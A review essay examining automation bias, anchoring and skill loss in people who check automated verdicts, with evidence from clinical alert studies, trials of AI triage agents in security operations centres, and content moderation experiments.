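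Workload made little difference to how often clinicians accepted reminders. Those with more visits a year than the median accepted 21.8%, and those with fewer accepted 20.6%. But with each additional reminder per visit, a clinician became 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. More than a quarter of all reminders were such repeats.

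Ancker and colleagues then followed six new reminders from the day they went live, and acceptance did not decline over time. So clinicians seem to be put off by repeated reminders more because the repeats contain nothing new about that patient than because they grow numb to a familiar message. But an earlier study they cite did find that clinicians grew numb, with responses to prompts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial falling from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Ancker and colleagues' measure of workload was also crude, since a clinician who sees many patients in a year isn't necessarily rushed when an alert appears.

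A high override rate doesn't by itself prove fatigue, because the doctor may be right to override the alert. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ran from 3.2% to over 90%, too wide a range for an average to mean much. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, searched 22 systematic reviews for a measurable definition of alert fatigue and found one. They propose looking for a sustained drop in appropriate responses from an established baseline. They add that a tired clinician should override every type of alert at a similar rate, whereas someone exercising judgement, good or bad, will override some types much more than others.

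By that test, many overrides look deliberate. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings about giving common painkillers to patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Clinicians overrode between 34% and 40% of the warnings in every year from 2020 to 2024, with no upward trend. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken these painkillers before and about 4% when the patient had not. Clinicians were therefore selective, but their decisions may still have been mistaken, since a patient who has taken the drugs without harm could still be harmed by taking them again.

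*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports a steeper gradient at one hospital. The system stopped 0.99% of the problem prescriptions that triggered a reminder, 54.2% of those that triggered a warning and 96.9% of those that triggered a mandatory alert. An optional reminder in a crowded system therefore seems close to useless. The high rate for mandatory alerts is presumably due as much to compulsion as to anyone's judgement.

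Doctors can also disregard a tool entirely. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one clinician said of the local system's poor alerts, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". Elastic's analysts treated their early AI summaries in much the same way.

These results suggest that removing repeated and uninformative items from a review queue would do more good than giving each reviewer fewer cases a year. They also suggest that the errors to worry about are real attacks the AI labels harmless. An analyst who has closed hundreds of false alarms is already inclined to close the next alert, and automation bias strengthens that inclination if the AI labels it harmless. When the AI labels an alert dangerous, automation bias counteracts alert fatigue instead.

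### Anchoring

A first answer can also pull a person's judgement towards it without replacing that judgement, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25 among people who had seen the 10 and 45 among those who had seen the 65, even though the number on the wheel was obviously irrelevant to the question.

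Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found something similar in 2023 when they asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast imaging. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced ones, the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong.

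Experience therefore helped, which slightly qualifies Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that experts are susceptible, since they may be less so than people with less experience. But the most experienced group had only five radiologists. The experiment also compared right suggestions with wrong ones rather than with unaided reading, so we can't tell how many of the errors the radiologists would have made anyway.

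It also doesn't show for certain that the cause was anchoring. The radiologists may have deferred to the AI because they reasoned that a system with a good record was probably right. Timing helps to separate the two explanations, since an anchor should most influence someone who hasn't yet formed a view, while a trusted adviser should be persuasive at any stage. Some evidence comes from older detection software for mammograms, which, as *The message matters* explains, places a conspicuous mark over tissue that looks suspicious. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* draws on several studies to suggest that people rely on these marks particularly heavily when they see them from the start, and less when the marks appear only after they have made an initial decision. This fits anchoring, but it also fits reluctance to change one's mind, which would make readers stick with their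 own wrong decisions too.

If anchoring affects a review queue, it should show most where people give graded judgements. Moderators who score posts for severity would lean towards the AI's scores, even when they disagree with the AI and have read every word of the post. Anchoring differs from skipping the check, so a log of review times would not reveal it, and extra time per item may not fix it. People who judge the answers of AI models are also prone to a related habit of looking mainly for support for an answer already on the screen.

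### Skill loss

The mechanisms so far act while the machine's verdict is in front of the reviewer, but skill loss would last beyond that. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), about people who supervise automated factories, power stations and aircraft. Engineers automate whatever they can, often because they think the human operator unreliable, and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But nobody can watch effectively for long when very little happens, and operators get worse at taking over because they no longer practise. The machine also tends to fail in unusual conditions, when taking over demands more skill than ordinary operation did.

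Bainbridge also argued that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, using more information, the person can't follow its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. An operator has to know the work well to do even that. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

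This argument rested on experience and earlier research. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues measured the performance of doctors who had worked with AI. The doctors worked at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find polyps during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. After the AI was introduced, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had its help. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

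If the AI caused that drop, the doctors lost about a fifth of their unaided detection rate within three months of getting used to it. But there are good reasons to doubt that the AI was the cause. The study had no comparison group of centres that never got the AI, so anything else that changed over those months could be responsible. The workload, for example, rose from 795 colonoscopies to 1,382, including those done with AI, and doctors in a hurry may find less. Even with the AI's help, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, below the old unaided rate. AI of this kind usually raises detection, so this result suggests that the patients were different or the doctors busier, although a real loss of skill could have lowered detection both with and without the AI.

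Three months also seems short for such experienced doctors to lose a perceptual skill. A change of habit is more plausible. They may have got used to waiting for the AI to mark a polyp and searched less actively when it was off. A habit might reverse in a week of unaided work, while a lost skill would need retraining. A study that withdrew the AI for good and tracked the doctors' detection rates for several months could show which explanation is right. Budzyń and colleagues' design couldn't, because their doctors kept switching between working with and without the AI.

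In a review queue, skill loss would show up on items with no AI verdict, such as those that arrive during an outage. Automation bias and anchoring don't predict worse performance on these items, because the reviewer has no verdict to follow. A reviewer who used to do well on them and now does badly has lost skill that a better display of the AI's output won't restore.

### Sensible economy or neglect?

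Much of this behavior could be sensible. Evans and colleagues call the low-prevalence effect "probably adaptive" in most circumstances, because someone who thinks they have seen a flying saucer is usually right to doubt it. A doctor who has already dismissed the same warning about a patient three times would probably learn nothing by reading it again. Despite their errors, Skitka's aided students outscored the unaided ones by five points.

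In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. Even a perfectly rational person with several instruments to watch will sometimes be looking at one when another fails. To show complacency, researchers have to work out how often a good observer would look and then show that people looked less often. Few experiments do this.

Nobody calculated that ideal for Skitka's first experiment either, but three details count against the charitable reading. First, the students could check the aid by glancing at another part of the screen. Second, they thought the aid announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, and a sensible person with that belief would check more than the true rate required. Third, if they were saving their attention for something else, the joystick task was the obvious use for it, yet they steered no better than the unaided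 students and reported the same difficulty and effort. The aid seems to have replaced their attention without freeing it for anything else. But the students had little to lose by being wrong, so even a glance may not have seemed worth the trouble.

The hospital evidence fits the economy explanation better, since the painkiller overrides tracked the patient's history and clinicians discounted repeats that added no new information. But it also suggests that people can trust a machine too little. The clinicians whom Ancker and colleagues studied accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts. Nurse practitioners accepted them over four times as often as doctors, after adjustment for factors such as how ill their patients were. If both groups were responding only to the worth of the alerts, their rates should not differ so much, unless their alerts differed in ways the adjustment missed. The nurse practitioners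 may have been too compliant, or the doctors too dismissive. Acceptance rates can't show which, and there were only 19 nurse practitioners.

The most informative evidence is therefore how reviewers respond when the risk changes. If an AI gets worse, an economical reviewer checks more once the errors start to show, while a neglectful one carries on as before. An economical reviewer should also spend longer on the kinds of item the AI has got wrong before, and on those where a mistake would be more serious. A researcher can test this by giving reviewers items with known answers and comparing how they respond to each kind. Review times alone are not enough, because a reviewer can take a long time and still be anchored to the AI's judgement.

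Even a reviewer who passes all these tests may check less than is good for everyone else. The reviewer or the employer gains the time saved, but the harm from a missed error usually falls on somebody else, such as a patient who takes two drugs that don't mix. A doctor who clicks past a hundred useless warnings to save an hour is using their own time sensibly, but whether checking would have been worth the hour depends on how serious the next warning is.

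## Does AI assistance help security analysts catch more attacks?

Many security teams get more alerts than they can check, and they can't tell which are false alarms, and so safe to ignore, without checking them. AI assistance therefore has to be compared both with an analyst checking an alert unaided and with nobody checking it, and it does much better in the comparison with nobody checking.

### How many alerts nobody opens

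The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, has surveyed security operations centers (SOCs) every year for a decade. Its paper *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), sponsored by the vendor TandemTrace, cites the 2025 survey as finding that two-thirds of teams can't keep pace with their alerts and that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. Neither figure appears in the survey's own report, *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025). Neither that report nor its successor, Crowley's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (444 respondents), gives the number of alerts a SOC receives or the share that are false.

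Most of the available figures come from companies that sell AI to SOCs. Prophet Security's *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report* gives an average of 960 alerts a day, with about 40% never investigated. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), based on the same company's survey of 250 people a year later, reports a median of roughly 100 alerts a day and a mean close to 1,000, so a few very large organisations evidently pull the average up. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) describes a survey sponsored by the vendor Crogl, which found an average of 4,330 alerts a day for seven staff, who investigated 37% of them. If all seven worked an eight-hour shift and did nothing else, they would have about two minutes for each alert they investigated, slightly less than the hurried analyst in the invented example.

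Hiring more people would not close a gap of that size. According to the SANS paper that TandemTrace sponsored, a team with 4,500 alerts a day would need 94 analysts to give each alert ten minutes. In the 2025 survey, Crowley found that a fully staffed SOC most often has two to ten people.

The share of alerts that are false is just as poorly documented. According to the sponsored paper, analysts spend 80% to 90% of their time on false positives. Lemon (2025), in *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey*, calls false positives the leading operational burden, but that doesn't show how common they are. In one of the few counts, experts at Microsoft examined 93 randomly chosen emails that employees had reported as suspicious and found that only 11 were malicious.

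Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2014 that the retailer Target's malware-detection software had raised an alarm on 30 November 2013, as intruders were installing the program they would use to send stolen data out of the network. Monitoring staff in Bangalore passed the warning to the company's security operations center in Minneapolis, which didn't act on it. The intruders took 40 million payment card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million people before Target removed the malware in mid-December. The breach cost the company $292 million before insurance.

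Target said that its security team had evaluated the activity behind the alert and decided that it didn't warrant immediate follow-up. Although people often cite Target as a case of too many alerts, the failure was a wrong judgement about an alert that had already reached the right people. The software could also have deleted the malware automatically, but the team had reportedly turned that function off.

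### Trials that found faster and better work

The most favourable evidence for AI-assisted review in security comes from an experiment by the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, and Dropzone AI, which makes the software they tested. They randomly assigned 148 people with experience in security operations centres or incident response to investigate two simulated alerts with either Dropzone's software or ordinary tools. People with the software finished the first alert, about unauthorised access to cloud storage, 45% faster and the second, about a series of failed logins, 61% faster.

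The Cloud Security Alliance also announced that analysts using AI were 22% to 29% more accurate. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives raw figures with smaller gaps: 97% against 86% on the first alert, and 85% against 81% on the second. The larger figures may measure something else. Dropzone AI's *Beyond the Hype* describes them as accuracy "in identifying required actions", but another page from the company applies them to reaching the correct conclusion.

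Even the smaller gains are substantial when combined with the time saved. If "45% faster" means 45% less time, assisted analysts reached about twice as many correct conclusions per hour as unassisted analysts on the first alert, and 2.7 times as many on the second. Their reports' scores for covering the key investigative steps also fell less between the two alerts, by 16% compared with 29% for unassisted analysts.

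But two alerts are a small sample of an analyst's work, and Dropzone AI's *CSA Benchmark Study* explains that both had already passed a first round of triage. The participants knew that each one deserved investigation. The experiment tested how well people investigate an alert that somebody has already picked out, and couldn't show whether they would have noticed an attack among hundreds of false alarms. The Alliance's announcement also doesn't mention any wrong conclusion by the software. Virtualization Review takes the two groups' similar confidence as a sign that people weren't relying too much on the AI, but people who agree with a correct AI without checking can feel just as confident as people who check.

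Microsoft's first trials of Security Copilot, its AI assistant for security staff, have a similar limit, because they measured the quality of the work that follows detection. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues) lists the tasks as summarising an incident, analysing a script, writing a report and choosing a response, all of which start from an incident that somebody has already found. In a trial with 147 security professionals, Microsoft (2024) reported an average score of 9.74 with the assistant and 9.07 without it, a 7% improvement that was just large enough to be statistically significant. It also reported that assisted professionals were 14% to 39% faster on three tasks and that their incident summaries contained 49% more facts.

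A separate trial with IT administrators, who manage accounts and devices, found a larger gain. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) reported that administrators using Copilot were 34.53% more accurate and took 29.79% less time. However, troubleshooting a failed sign-in differs considerably from looking for an intruder, and an administrator often finds out soon afterwards whether the fix worked.

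### Studies that measured only speed

Studies of working security operations centres, unlike experiments, usually have no known correct answers against which to check analysts' decisions. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared organisations that had adopted Security Copilot with others that had not. Three months after adoption, the average time to resolve an incident had fallen by 30.13% relative to the comparison group. The organisations chose whether to adopt it, and Bono and colleagues acknowledge that unobserved differences could explain some of the result. More importantly, the result doesn't show whether analysts caught more attacks, because an incident counts as resolved when somebody closes it, and quickly dismissing a real intrusion also lowers the average.

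Vendors' surveys and product reports have the same gap. In Kohgadai's survey, 72% of teams using AI said it had cut investigation time by at least a quarter. Microsoft's *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (2024) describes a system that recommends verdicts and responses, and reports that 89% of user feedback was positive. That feedback measures approval, and it can't reflect errors that users didn't notice.

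The most detailed fieldwork comes from a university security operations center, where two researchers took jobs as entry-level analysts and built an AI agent to help with the work. The agent looks up the addresses in an alert, searches the logs, identifies the device and its owner, and drafts a report with a verdict. Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou timed the two researchers on eight real tickets for *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, presented at a workshop in February 2026. The two researchers processed each ticket once by hand and once with the agent, alternating which came first.

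In total, the work took 105 minutes by hand and 68 with the agent, a saving of 36%, but the saving depended heavily on which method came first. The agent saved 56% of the time on the four tickets that the researchers had already worked through by hand. It saved only 4% on the four where the agent came first, because the researchers already knew the answer when they started the manual round. A fairer comparison uses only first attempts, which averaged 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 with the agent, a saving of 37%, though the two averages come from different tickets.

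The agent made at least one mistake, and the researcher reviewing its work caught it. An alert warned of a possible attack on a web server's database using a command called REVERSE. The agent saw that the alert's signature matched and that a threat database had flagged the sender, so it called the traffic malicious and recommended isolating the server. The researcher told it to look at the traffic itself, which was a request for an image with "Reverse(1)" in its file name. The agent then changed its verdict.

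This is a good example of a person improving an AI's work, but the reviewer had helped build the agent and knew how it tended to behave. The error was also a false alarm, which invites scrutiny because it calls for drastic action. Banstola and colleagues didn't test whether the reviewer would have caught a real attack that the agent had labeled harmless.

In a follow-up, *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) gave the agent to other analysts at the same SOC for four months. The analysts reused its output in their closing reports more than 90% of the time. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time, though the estimate relies on the analysts' memory of how long tickets took by hand. The analysts also chose which tickets to use the agent on, and may have picked ones that suited it.

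One would expect a 90% reuse rate whether analysts carefully check an agent that is nearly always right or paste in whatever it writes. The follow-up's main findings concern use and time, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. The agent's work should be easier to check because it lays out its evidence in the same format as an analyst would and attaches a screenshot of each lookup. Banstola and colleagues found that being able to verify the output easily seemed to matter most for whether analysts adopted it. However, a screenshot proves only that a lookup happened, not that the address came from the ticket, which was the problem with the made-up addresses in the trial by Albanese and colleagues.

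Other analysts use language models in a more limited way. Banstola and colleagues summarise a study by Singh and colleagues of 3,090 questions that 45 SOC analysts asked language models over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted help understanding raw logs and improving their writing, and they made the decisions themselves. An analyst who asks what a command does isn't given a verdict to follow, although a wrong explanation could still mislead them. Banstola and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 18 analysts worked with summaries of 50 real incidents. Fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or added errors, while those that analysts wrote with the model's help took less effort and were easier to read.

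Two practitioners who spent six months in working SOCs gave a less favourable account. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' summary of a Dark Reading article, analysts had to review the AI's triage so often that they lost much of the expected saving. Adapting the tools to each organisation's data often took weeks or months, though vendors had described it as quick. Without product names or error counts, this account is hard to weigh against the trials, but it matches Elastic's experience before its agents had enough context.

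### What happened when the AI was wrong

One trial did plant wrong verdicts. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft agent that judges emails employees have reported as suspicious. The participants were 167 security analysts from outside the company, each with 25 emails to classify as malicious or not. One group of 52 worked unaided, with the emails in random order. Another group of 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short reason for it, and got the emails it called malicious first. (The remaining 59 got the same order without knowing that an AI had set it.)

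The agent had made no mistakes on the emails in the collection, so Bono invented some. Each assisted analyst got one malicious email that the agent had supposedly cleared and one harmless email that it had supposedly flagged as malicious. To make the agent's reasons for these verdicts plausible, Bono took them from similar emails. A fake Microsoft 365 message, for instance, came with the agent's reason for clearing a genuine one. The analysts' instructions stated that the agent was right about 80% of the time when it labeled an email malicious and 95% of the time when it labeled one not malicious.

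Assisted analysts missed 46% of the malicious emails that the agent wrongly labelled harmless, while unaided analysts missed 17% of the same emails. When the agent called an email malicious, the two groups performed about equally well, whether or not the agent was right. One would expect this asymmetry if a harmless label reinforces an analyst's existing inclination to close the alert.

Assistance also greatly reduced false alarms when the agent was correct. Unaided analysts wrongly called 35% of ordinary harmless emails malicious, while assisted analysts did so for 14% of those that the agent had correctly cleared. The table applies the trial's percentages to a queue of five malicious and 20 harmless emails, like the one each analyst received.

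| Who judges | Attacks missed (of 5) | False alarms (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided analysts | 0.9 | 7.1 |
| Assisted analysts reading everything | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| Assisted analysts reading only what the agent flagged | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| The agent alone | 1.0 | 1.0 |

AI assistance more than halved the number of false alarms but didn't change the number of missed attacks. Analysts did slightly better on the attacks the agent had flagged, but they did worse on the one it had cleared, which cancelled the gain. They also spent 53% longer on malicious emails when assisted, which supports the hope that assistance frees attention for real threats. But the whole queue took only 11% less time, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

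The agent alone made fewer errors than the assisted analysts, who corrected about one of its two mistakes but added about three of their own, mostly by rejecting its correct judgments that an email was harmless. The trial awarded four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, so a missed attack counted more than a false alarm. The agent alone would still have done best, losing 5.0 points, compared with 7.0 for the assisted analysts and 10.7 for the unaided ones.

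These numbers are rough because each assisted analyst saw only one planted error of each kind. The false reasons did not obviously contradict the email, whereas a real mistake might be easier to notice. The order of the emails may also have contributed, since assisted analysts saw the falsely cleared attack in a long run of harmless messages, while the unaided group's queue was mixed. Even so, a gap of 29 percentage points is large, and this is the most direct evidence available that professional analysts catch fewer of an AI's errors when they can see its verdict.

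### Leaving the cleared emails unread

Microsoft's product closes the emails it classifies as harmless and sends analysts the rest (the third row of the table). Bono's best-known results describe this arrangement. When the agent made no mistakes, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the unaided group. When a fifth of the emails were malicious and the agent missed a fifth of those, analysts found 3.1 times as many. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from not reading the cleared emails, and the other 17% came from the agent's verdicts and reasons.

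When announcing new features, Microsoft (2026) said independent randomised studies had found verdicts to be "77% more accurate". But Bono works at Microsoft, and the 77% comes from the calculation in which the agent made no mistakes. It is the gain in F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are genuine. With an agent that is right 80% of the time on both measures, the gain was 48%, all from fewer false alarms. The share of attacks found was 70%, compared with 79% for unaided analysts. Bono notes that this difference was not statistically significant, but a trial of this size could easily miss a real loss of several points.

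Analysts disagreed with the agent on slightly more than half of the attacks it wrongly cleared, which weakens Bono's argument that there is little point in showing them cleared emails because they tend to agree with the agent. Based on the trial's figures, reading the cleared emails would raise the share of attacks caught from 70% to 81%. It would take up about seven-tenths of the analysts' time, and each attack found there would take about 17 times as long to find as one among the flagged emails. That may be too much time to spend on ordinary phishing, but it could be worthwhile for a team guarding a payment network.

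### Does early experience fix how much analysts trust the AI?

The research on automation bias among security analysts is thin. Tilbury and Flowerday (2024), in *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, warn that more automation in SOCs increases the risk of automation bias and complacency. Crowley raises a similar worry in the 2026 survey, and considers an analyst who trusts a tool a bigger risk than a bad tool. In that survey, 79% of respondents used AI but only 36% had made it part of a defined workflow, and most of the others had no agreed way to check its output.

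*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) examines how people develop trust in AI security recommendations. Participants, not all of them professional analysts, reviewed a series of simulated alerts with an AI that was sometimes misleading. Those who saw it get the first alerts right often came to accept its recommendations almost automatically, and decided faster as they went on. Those who saw it make an early mistake kept checking and overriding it, even after it improved. Definite wording also made people more likely to accept a recommendation than cautious wording did.

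If this is right, two analysts in a SOC could use the same tool and one would accept everything while the other rechecked everything, depending on whether they encountered an error in their first week. But the paper doesn't report the number of participants or the acceptance rates. It also describes everyone as seeing the same alerts in the same order, which is hard to reconcile with a comparison between people who did and didn't encounter an early error. The pattern is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it.

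The finding about wording needs a better test, because it would be easy to act on. Elastic instructs its summarising agent not to hedge. The confident wording saves reading time, but it may also lead people to accept wrong verdicts.

### Is a machine's check better than none?

Defenders of AI triage can accept most of this and still recommend it. They argue that a team that leaves half its alerts unopened should compare the AI with no review of those alerts, rather than with a careful analyst. Kamal Shah, Prophet Security's chief executive, told Expert Insights, in *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts*, that the most successful organisations use AI to investigate every alert. Shah's company sells that service, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. A team that doesn't open an alert has in effect treated it as harmless, so nothing changes if the AI also calls it harmless.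 If the AI flags it, somebody may find an attack that would have gone unnoticed.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a SOC gets 1,000 alerts, 100 of them attacks, and has time to open 370, matching the 37% share in Crogl's survey. If analysts choose alerts at random and recognise 82% of the attacks they see, roughly the rate for Bono's unaided analysts, they catch about 30. Now suppose an AI screens all 1,000 alerts and flags 80 of the attacks along with 20 harmless alerts. If analysts confirm 88% of the flagged attacks, the rate in Bono's trial, they catch about 70. They would still catch about 30 if the AI flagged only 35 of the attacks.

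This comparison is too generous to the AI, though, because no SOC picks alerts at random. Detection software assigns each alert a severity, and analysts start with the most severe. If 90 of the 100 attacks are among the 370 alerts that the team would open without the AI, the team catches 74 attacks without it and 70 with it. The share of alerts that nobody opens is therefore a poor measure of how many attacks a team misses. To find out, the team would have to investigate a sample of the unopened alerts. Expert Insights reports that many ignored alerts later became incidents, but its evidence is self-reported by respondents to Prophet's survey.

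The benefit also depends on how many false alarms the AI raises. Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*, gave eight language models 178 alerts that people had already labelled. Several were good at recognising the genuine alerts. When the models also had to rank alerts by urgency, some found most of the serious ones but rated too many others as serious. A much simpler statistical method scored best overall at separating true alerts from false ones. If only 15% of the flags in the example were genuine, the 80 attacks would come with about 450 false alarms, and the team would have time for only seven in ten flags. It would catch 49 attacks, which is still more than 30, but this assumes that analysts keep recognising 88% of attacks when most flags are false. The research on rare targets suggests they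 wouldn't.

An AI that screens every alert will clear some that an analyst would otherwise have opened. For those alerts, the AI should be compared with the analyst, and in the phishing trial that comparison showed that the AI's clearance made people miss more attacks. A cautious team could keep its existing review and use the AI only on the alerts that analysts wouldn't open. It would then lose nothing on the alerts it already opens, provided that following up the AI's flags didn't take time away from them. But it would give up most of the saving that vendors promise, since in Bono's trial that saving came from not reading what the agent had cleared.

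Records can also lose the distinction between an unopened alert and a cleared one. Before the SOC adopts the AI, a manager can see that 630 of 1,000 alerts are waiting. Afterwards, all 1,000 have a verdict, including the 20 attacks that the AI called harmless. Crowley found that the number of incidents handled has been the most commonly reported SOC measure for ten years in a row. A SOC that reports its work this way will appear to have eliminated its backlog whether the AI catches most of the attacks or very few.

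The argument also doesn't cover alerts like Target's. The software had flagged the intrusion and people had passed the warning on, so a second tool labeling it malicious might have made no difference. An AI might have changed the SOC's decision by tracing the alert to the program collecting card data and showing where that data was about to go. Of the studies here, the Cloud Security Alliance's experiment comes closest to testing that kind of help. Analysts in it were faster and more accurate with AI assistance.

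## Does AI assistance help content moderators judge better?

Moderators' errors are harder to count than security analysts' errors because two careful moderators can disagree about whether a post breaks a rule, whereas an intruder either got into a network or didn't. Most experiments score moderators against labels that other people have argued over, but a few have measured both speed and accuracy. Meanwhile, the largest platforms have begun to hand moderation to AI instead of using AI to help human moderators.

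### What reaches a moderator

Most content that a large platform removes comes down before a person reviews it. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* summarizes TikTok's European report for the second half of 2025. TikTok removed 112 million items, and automated systems acted on 93.8% of the violating content before anyone had looked at it. Moderators therefore saw roughly 7 million of the removed items first, and they also looked at an unknown number of posts that they left up. Moderators handle appeals too, so they review some of the software's decisions.

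How long moderators get for each item is poorly documented. Platforms publish the number of violations they find, but Calabrese and colleagues point out that data on moderators' performance, including any quotas, is not public. The best figures on time therefore come from experiments. At the Snapchat moderators' average of 18 seconds a post, someone who did nothing else for eight hours would judge about 1,600 posts. The fastest moderator's pace would give about 4,400 and the slowest's about 640. These figures are extrapolations from an experiment, not working quotas. The moderators knew the researchers were timing them and judged only text, while most of them usually deal with posts that combine text with images or video.

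The gap in speed between the fastest and slowest moderators is also far larger than the effect of any assistance researchers have tested. If an experiment gave help to one group and not another, a few fast moderators in the group with help could easily make a useless tool look useful. Calabrese and colleagues avoided this problem by having every moderator work both with and without help.

### Faster, with no more mistakes

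Each of the 25 moderators judged 800 posts without help, 800 with the text of the rule each post supposedly broke, and 800 with labels on the offending words. The order varied by moderator.

The text of the rule made no difference to speed. The labels saved 1.34 seconds a post, or 7.4%, which comes to about 18 minutes over 800 posts. Nine moderators became significantly faster with the labels, 13 didn't change and three became slower. All three slower moderators had started with the labels, and the researchers suspect these moderators were still getting used to unfamiliar posts. Nearly half the moderators said the posts differed from those they normally review.

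Some of the explanations in the experiment were wrong. A tenth of the posts broke no rule but had explanations suggesting that they did. For example, one post repeated an insult against women to reject it, and the labels marked the insult but not the rejection. Another tenth were hateful but had the wrong words labelled. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy, either overall or on the posts with wrong explanations.

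That result favours AI assistance. If moderators make the same decisions in 7.4% less time, they remove about 8% more errors per hour, so review capacity rises along with throughput. The moderators' comments may explain why accuracy held up. They described the labels as a guide and said they still had to read the whole post for context, and some noticed and complained about the wrong explanations. The labels also sat on the post itself, so a moderator could hardly read them without reading some of the post.

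But only the harmless posts tested whether a wrong explanation could mislead people. On the hateful posts with the wrong words labelled, a moderator who blindly followed the explanation would still have reached the right verdict. Each setting had about 2,000 judgements of harmless posts, enough to reveal a large rise in wrongful removals. However, no explanation presented a hateful post as harmless, which is the kind of error that caused the harm in Bono's phishing trial.

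Overall accuracy is also a weak measure, because a moderator who pressed "violation" every time would have scored 90%, close to the 92% the best moderator achieved without help. The "correct" answers came from a public dataset labelled by crowdworkers, so some of the moderators' apparent mistakes may have been labelling errors.

Finally, Calabrese and colleagues took the explanations from the dataset, not from an AI, and added errors by hand, because the best model then available for writing them was too unreliable. The experiment therefore shows what accurate explanations can do for moderators. Models have improved greatly since then, but a platform would still need to check how accurate its own explanations are.

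### More accurate, but slower

Labelling the offending words is less useful when a post is hateful but contains no hateful words. *BiasX* (2023) tested explanations that state what a post implies and about whom. In the study, 454 crowdworkers acted as moderators, and each judged 30 posts. Ten posts were easy. An automated classifier had misjudged the other 20, half of which were subtly hateful and half of which looked hateful but were harmless. These 20 posts resemble the errors that human review is supposed to catch.

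When experts wrote the explanations, accuracy rose by 7.2 percentage points on the subtly hateful posts and by 7.7 points on the harmless ones. When OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote them, accuracy on the subtly hateful posts rose by only 2.4 points. The model misinterpreted four of those ten posts. It explained one of them as harmless, and this misled people. Only 39.8% of those who saw that explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw none. The Snapchat experiment left out this case, where the explanation is wrong.

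A good explanation could help just as much. Without an explanation, 60.3% of participants failed to flag a stereotype about transgender people. The model's explanation raised the share who flagged it by about 20 percentage points, slightly more than the experts' explanation did.

Participants also rejected correct explanations. The experts' explanations were always correct, but participants who read them misjudged 36% of the subtly hateful posts. Some may have disagreed with the researchers about what counts as hateful, since liberal participants matched the researchers' labels more often than conservative ones. Participants who read the model's explanations judged 77.4% of all posts correctly, while the explanations were correct for 83.3%. As with Bono's phishing agent, people would have scored higher by always agreeing with the AI.

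Both kinds of explanation added four to five seconds to the typical decision. Reading time alone does not account for the delay, because a version that named only the targeted group, in one or two words, also added four seconds. That version did not improve accuracy, and more people found the task mentally demanding with it (56%, against 41% with the full explanations). To judge more accurately, people evidently needed useful information as well as more time thinking.

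At the Snapchat moderators' pace, an extra four or five seconds would lengthen each decision by about a quarter. The experts' explanations raised accuracy on subtly hateful posts from roughly 55% to a little over 60%, a relative gain of about an eighth. A moderator with more of these posts than they could review would therefore recognise fewer per hour with the explanations than without. The explanations are more useful if the platform shows them only on hard posts, as *BiasX* suggests, or if it has enough staff to review everything anyway.

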